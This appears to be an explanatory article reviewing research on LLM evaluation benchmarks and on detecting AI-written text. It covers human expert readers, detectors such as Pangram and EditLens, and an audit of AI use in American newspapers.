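Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions and concluded that models do much better on precision (the share of claims with support) than on recall. This held for biographies and a mixed set of questions, but on the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 42.6% on recall and 38.6% on precision.

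On biographies, no model got above 14.1% precision, though ChatGPT had scored 58.3% in 2023 when people did the checking. Newer models are unlikely to have got so much worse. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims, so the low scores probably reflect thin evidence more than false statements. Language models also do all the extracting, rating and checking, and an error at any step carries through to the final score. The weighting is a sensible fix for the missing-fact problem, but I wouldn't rely on its absolute numbers until people have checked a good sample of the judgements.

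### Novels and live websites

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), by Karpinska, Thai, Lo, Goyal and Iyyer, introduced NoCha, a benchmark that tests whether a model has understood a whole book, which checking single facts doesn't show. It uses 67 mostly new novels because a model's training data may include plot summaries and discussions of older ones. People who had read the novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differed only slightly. The model gets the full text of the book, judges each claim separately, and earns credit for a pair only if it gets both right.

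A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on each claim and so a 25% chance of getting both right. A model that always answers "true" scores zero. Scoring by pairs makes results look low to anyone used to ordinary accuracy. If mistakes on the two claims were independent, a model that was right on 75% of single claims would get only about 56% of pairs, which is roughly what GPT-4o, the best model of the time, scored. No model that outsiders could download and run did better than guessing.

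All of those models are now long out of date, so their scores can't show whether today's models understand novels. The format also allows a model to give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and some of the models' explanations for correct verdicts were wrong.

BEARCUBS (2025), by Song, Thai, Pham, Chang, Mazin Nadaf and Iyyer, tests web agents, programs that use a browser to carry out tasks. It has 111 questions about live web pages, and some require video, audio or 3D content that an agent can't bypass by reading text, according to the survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024). People answered about 85% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's Operator, the best computer-using agent in the first round of tests, answered under a quarter correctly.

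That gap closed quickly when OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent answered about two thirds of the questions later in 2025, though that agent too is now more than a year old. With 111 questions, a score like that has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the benchmark can detect a jump of this size but not small differences between agents. Live pages also change, so someone has to keep checking that the questions still have the same answers.

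### Readers who can spot AI writing

Earlier research had mostly found that people can't tell AI text from human text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that accuracy depends heavily on the reader. They began with five freelancers and 60 articles, half written by professional journalists and half generated by GPT-4o from the same headlines. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did no better than chance. They labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, and rated their own confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes.

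Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's. These five "experts" read 300 articles in five rounds, without training or feedback on their mistakes. Later rounds used other models, paraphrased text, and articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, which was instructed to avoid the clues the experts had described. By majority vote, the five misjudged one of the 300 articles, taking an AI article for human.

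This table gives the percentage of AI articles caught in each round, and the percentage of all 150 human articles wrongly flagged:

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Weakest expert | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 2.0 |
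| GPTZero | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Pangram was the only detector to come close to the vote. Its 2% false positive rate is higher than the 0.5% limit that Jabarian and Imas found it could meet, but that 2% is only three articles. The makers of Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, gave the researchers free access. The open-source detector Binoculars failed almost completely on disguised text.

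The experts most often mentioned vocabulary, in 53% of their explanations, such as the words "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next at 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. They also noticed quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One expert looked at names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. The untrained readers mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines.

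The experts relied on different clues, which is probably why their vote was more accurate than any single expert. The weakest expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author. That worked until o1-pro started using them, after which this expert missed every disguised article. Another expert mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude round for AI writing. One expert's opinion is therefore much weaker evidence than the main result suggests.

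Of the five experts, the first attracted attention by scoring well, so only the four recruited afterwards are a fair test of whether frequent users have this skill. All four did well in the first round, but if only half of such users had the skill, four out of four would still happen one time in 16. The skill is therefore likely to be fairly common among people who write with AI a lot, but the result doesn't show that most of them have it.

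The vote made no errors on the 150 human articles, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would be a serious problem for an editor who checks thousands of submissions. All the human articles were edited American journalism of under 1,000 words, and each AI article came entirely from a model. The study didn't test student essays, writing by people whose first language isn't English, or drafts that a person and a model wrote together. The models date from 2024, and the weakest expert performed far worse on o1-pro, which shows that a reader's favourite clue can quickly stop working.

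## AI-written text in published writing, and his public statements

Expert readers can judge a few hundred articles, but measuring AI text across newspapers or the web takes software. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) showed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that rewording AI text made it much harder for the detectors of the time to catch. They also proposed a retrieval-based defence that doesn't depend on how a text reads. Iyyer was one of the paper's two senior authors.

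### Searching a provider's records

In this defence, the company that runs a language model keeps a copy of everything the model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company looks for the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. One version of the search turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. If $v$ is the vector for the submitted text and $v_i$ the vector for stored output number $i$, the score is

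$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{v \cdot v_i}{|v|\,|v_i|}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and a reworded copy scores lower but still fairly high because it means nearly the same thing. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search method that compares words, and it worked better. Rewording probably leaves many names and technical terms in place.

Krishna and colleagues tested the defence on two databases, each with 15 million passages written by a model. With the threshold set to wrongly match 1% of human-written texts, the search caught 97.3% of reworded passages in the database based on old books and 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. Growing the database from one million passages to 15 million had lowered the detection rate by one percentage point on the books and almost ten on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result is more worrying because a popular chatbot can produce 15 million outputs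 in days. Krishna and colleagues thought a 1% false positive rate was probably too high for practical use. The search also needs about 50 words or word pieces to work well.

The bigger obstacle is that only the provider can run it. A teacher would need every major AI company to cooperate, and a model running on someone's own computer leaves no central record. The company must also store the text it generates for users, and even a search service that answers only yes or no could reveal something about what those users had asked for. Storage was a smaller problem, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would need about five terabytes a month.

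Detectors that look only at the text have since become much better at catching reworded AI writing. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4, the company's 2026 detector, caught 95.1% of reworded AI essays in one benchmark. Across a wider set of attempts to disguise AI text, its detection rate fell by an average of 4.9 points. However, it also flagged 54.6% of human essays that a language model had lightly corrected.

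### Measuring how much AI edited a text

A yes-or-no detector cannot accurately classify an essay that a person wrote and a model lightly edited. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector that scores how much AI changed a text. Iyyer is the last of the paper's four authors.

They collected human-written reviews, stories, educational articles and news, and had three language models edit them using instructions from a set of 303. They then measured the distance between each edited text and its original, in one version as 1 minus the similarity between the two texts' vectors. They trained EditLens to predict this distance from the edited text alone, because an editor or teacher rarely has the original.

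The method makes sense only if this distance matches people's judgments of how heavily a text was edited. To test this, Thai and colleagues had three people who read a lot of AI text choose the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. They then treated the distance as a fourth judge. Excluding pairs that people called a tie, agreement among the four was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

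EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of test texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the Pangram detector of the time. EditLens had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same process. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails and to 85.0 on text from another AI model, neither of which was in its training data.

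Thai and colleagues also ran 197 human texts through nine editing options in the writing assistant Grammarly. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. This difference is useful for a school that allows proofreading but not rewriting.

In a separate test, *SnapJudge* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.651 between EditLens scores and the amount of AI editing, slightly above the 0.624 for the paper's own detector. A correlation of that size is high enough to sort essays roughly from least to most edited, but much too low to support a claim that AI did 40% of the work on one student's essay.

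### The newspaper audit

In a revised preprint, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) report using Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 17,059 of them, about 9%, as partly or fully AI-generated. It labeled 57% of the flagged articles fully AI-generated and the rest mixed. The mixed label doesn't show what the AI did, which could be rewriting a paragraph or drafting a whole section from notes.

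Smaller newspapers had a higher share of flagged articles, at 9.3% compared with 1.7% for those with a circulation above 100,000. The gap narrows to 8.5% against 5.0% if each newspaper counts equally, so a few prolific newspapers account for much of it. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half of the newspapers.

Rates differed even more by owner, with Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media over 15% and Hearst and Nash Holdings under 1%. Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports at Advance Publications, which discloses AI use for some of that content. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, and 8% for articles in English. Machine translation doesn't seem to explain this difference, because translating 300 English articles with GPT-4.1 tended to lower their scores.

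At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces from that summer and 0.7% of news articles. The combined figures hide a big difference between the papers:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |

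Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors such as politicians and executives. Regular columnists were flagged at a rate below 0.5%. Pangram classified about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, meaning it also found human writing in them.

Few newspapers told their readers about AI use. The October 2025 preprint and the abstract of the ACL version both report five disclosures in a sample of 100 flagged articles. The revised preprint doubles the sample to 200, each from a different newspaper, and finds seven disclosures by authors. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI. Two of those banned its use, so either their flagged articles broke the rules or Pangram misclassified them.

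Some other figures also changed. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, a report on the 2025 preprint, ranked Advance second among owners, at 13.4%, but CherryRoad's rate in the revised text is higher. The report also mentioned 219 flagged opinion articles. The revised preprint gives 219 as the number of authors, and its percentages imply about 430 articles.

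Russell and colleagues also checked facts by hand in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. AI may not have caused all of this difference, since newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

### The dispute over Pangram

Pangram, which employs three of the audit's authors, benefits if people believe that AI text is common and that its product can find it. Three of the four EditLens authors were also at the company. Jenna Russell, the audit's first author, co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4 with company staff. These ties make outside checks of the results more important, though they don't make the results wrong.

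The most useful thing to check is the false positive rate. The table shows how many articles Pangram would flag by mistake at different rates if people had written all 186,507:

| Basis for the rate | False positive rate | Wrongly flagged articles | Share of the 17,059 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic round number | 1% | 1,865 | 11% |
| Upper estimate from opinion pieces before ChatGPT | 0.23% | 429 | 2.5% |
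| Observed rate on those opinion pieces | 0.10% | 185 | 1.1% |
| Jabarian and Imas's separate test | 0.08% | 149 | 0.9% |

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, about 8% of the articles would contain AI text. The opinion pieces are a good check on that rate because they were published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with a chatbot. Pangram flagged only five of the 5,029. Jabarian and Imas, who are not on the Pangram team, got a similar result.

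In the audit, Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles at the three big papers, so its false positive rate on national news can't be much above 0.7%. The 2% rate in the 2025 study of expert readers was probably due to chance. The rate for local papers is less certain because weather and sports reports often follow a template, which might confuse a detector. But Pangram flagged under 1% of articles at Hearst, which owns many regional papers, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the 9%.

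GPTZero, a competing detector, gives some further support. On 1,000 news articles, it agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4% of its "AI" labels. If Pangram were wrong every time GPTZero disagreed with an "AI" label, the share of fully AI-generated articles would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%. Many of these disagreements are probably GPTZero's errors, since it missed more AI articles than Pangram in the expert-reader study.

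None of this settles a case like that of Sally McGraw, the writer whose sample several detectors flagged. An average error rate is little help in judging one disputed text, especially when those detectors may be less accurate than Pangram. Pew Research Center similarly notes that detectors sometimes misjudge individual documents, even though patterns are visible across very large collections.

A flag's reliability also depends on where it appears. With a 0.1% false positive rate, about one in 90 flags in the whole audit would be wrong, but about one in seven would be wrong on the news pages of the three national papers, where flags are rare. A flag is therefore weaker evidence for an editor who almost never receives AI text than for one who receives it every day.

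Some disputes may come from light editing. A person who writes an article and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar can truthfully say they wrote it, but Pangram may still flag it. It is reasonable to object to calling this "AI writing", and the objection raises the question of who came up with the content.

### From wording to stories and ideas

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier can recognise AI fiction from its storytelling, without using its style. Iyyer is the fourth of five authors. The team took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five models. The full set contains 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words.

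Another language model then answered 304 multiple-choice questions about each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time and whether the narrator spells out the moral. The classifier used only those answers. Without the questions about style, its average F1 score for telling human stories from AI ones was 93.2 out of 100. AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow one tidy plot, while human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

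A classifier that read the actual text scored 99.9, so wording is still the better clue for catching AI fiction. Plot may remain useful for longer, because changing it means rewriting the story. Style is easy to change, and Russell and colleagues cite research in which training a model to imitate human style cut detection of its creative writing from 97% to 3%.

The study compares published fiction with stories that models wrote from a prompt, so some of the difference may come from comparing finished work with first drafts. It also doesn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the stories, the question that first drew Iyyer to the field.

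IdeaLens, from autumn 2026, extends this approach to other kinds of writing. Rajendhran and colleagues begin with an opinion piece that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published in the *Wall Street Journal* that August. Pangram labelled it 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, a claim that a detector based on wording can't test.

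IdeaLens first uses a language model to reduce a document to an outline, in which each item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of what the author says. A second model then estimates from the outline whether a person or an AI supplied the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the second model on outlines of about 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled as fully human or fully AI. They reworded these outlines to remove the original phrasing. For comparison, they trained another model, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

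To test AI writing based on human plans, they gave language models prompts ranging from just the topic of a human-written document to its full outline. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the resulting texts when the prompt gave only the topic and 6.8% when it gave the full outline. When the plans came from AI-written documents, it flagged more than 96% at every level of detail.

For the opposite case, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. The table shows the percentage of texts that each detector flagged:

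| Text | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing from a full human outline | 6.8 | 86.5 | 92.4 |
| Human essays that AI rewrote, keeping the content | 2.6 | 77.1 | 94.3 |
| Human stories from AI outlines | 68.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| The original AI stories | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |

ProseLens differs from IdeaLens only in its input, so the outlines must be responsible for the different results, which is strong evidence that IdeaLens responds to content. The test with human plans is somewhat generous, though, because few people give a chatbot a complete outline of a finished article. Flags dropped most when the prompts added specific content to the structure, so a person who supplies only a topic and a rough structure should still expect a flag.

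The story test is small, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. IdeaLens misclassified 16 stories, and 12 of those had fantasy or speculative elements, often because the writers had added events or details of their own. Those stories had ideas from both a person and an AI, but IdeaLens can only label a story as one or the other.

A more basic weakness is that IdeaLens relies on Pangram's labels. Those labels are based on who wrote the words, so if a person wrote up a chatbot's argument, the training data would count the ideas as human. If Pangram tended to mislabel one kind of human writing, IdeaLens could learn the same mistake. But it flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT, so a large error of that kind is unlikely on ordinary web text.

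IdeaLens also misses more stories by newer models. It caught 97% of stories by the models in the StoryScope study but only 51–79% of those by four newer models. Outlining a document again can also change the verdict. Across five outlines of each document, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only about half of those near the threshold. IdeaLens flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's article too, but Rajendhran and colleagues rightly say that this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote it.

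The web documents came from WildAI, a dataset in *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?*, a 2026 paper about AI-generated web text. Iyyer wrote the paper with Russell, Wieting, Thai, Spero, Emi and Ben Glickenhaus. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate combines several detectors and corrects for their errors. Companies train new language models on pages like these.

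### Public statements

When the newspaper preprint appeared in October 2025, Iyyer told Maryland Today that readers generally can't know whether a person or an AI wrote the news or opinion they read. "It makes it hard to trust the factuality of the content," he said, because chatbots often get facts wrong or invent them. The expert readers in his 2025 study could usually tell the difference, but most newspaper readers probably use AI less than those experts do. The Maryland Today article drew partly on a Pangram press release.

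Iyyer's position on disclosure is clearest in the newspaper study, where he and his co-authors ask newspapers to say publicly which uses of AI are acceptable without disclosure, which require it, and which they forbid. They also propose that outside opinion writers declare their AI use when they submit an article, and suggest that editors may want to check submissions themselves. They say AI can help with some tasks, such as grammar checking and routine weather reports.

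Thai and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the detector EditLens could lead to false accusations, causing undeserved punishment and emotional harm. Iyyer and his co-authors write that nobody should treat the predictions of IdeaLens, another detector, as conclusive evidence of AI use on their own.
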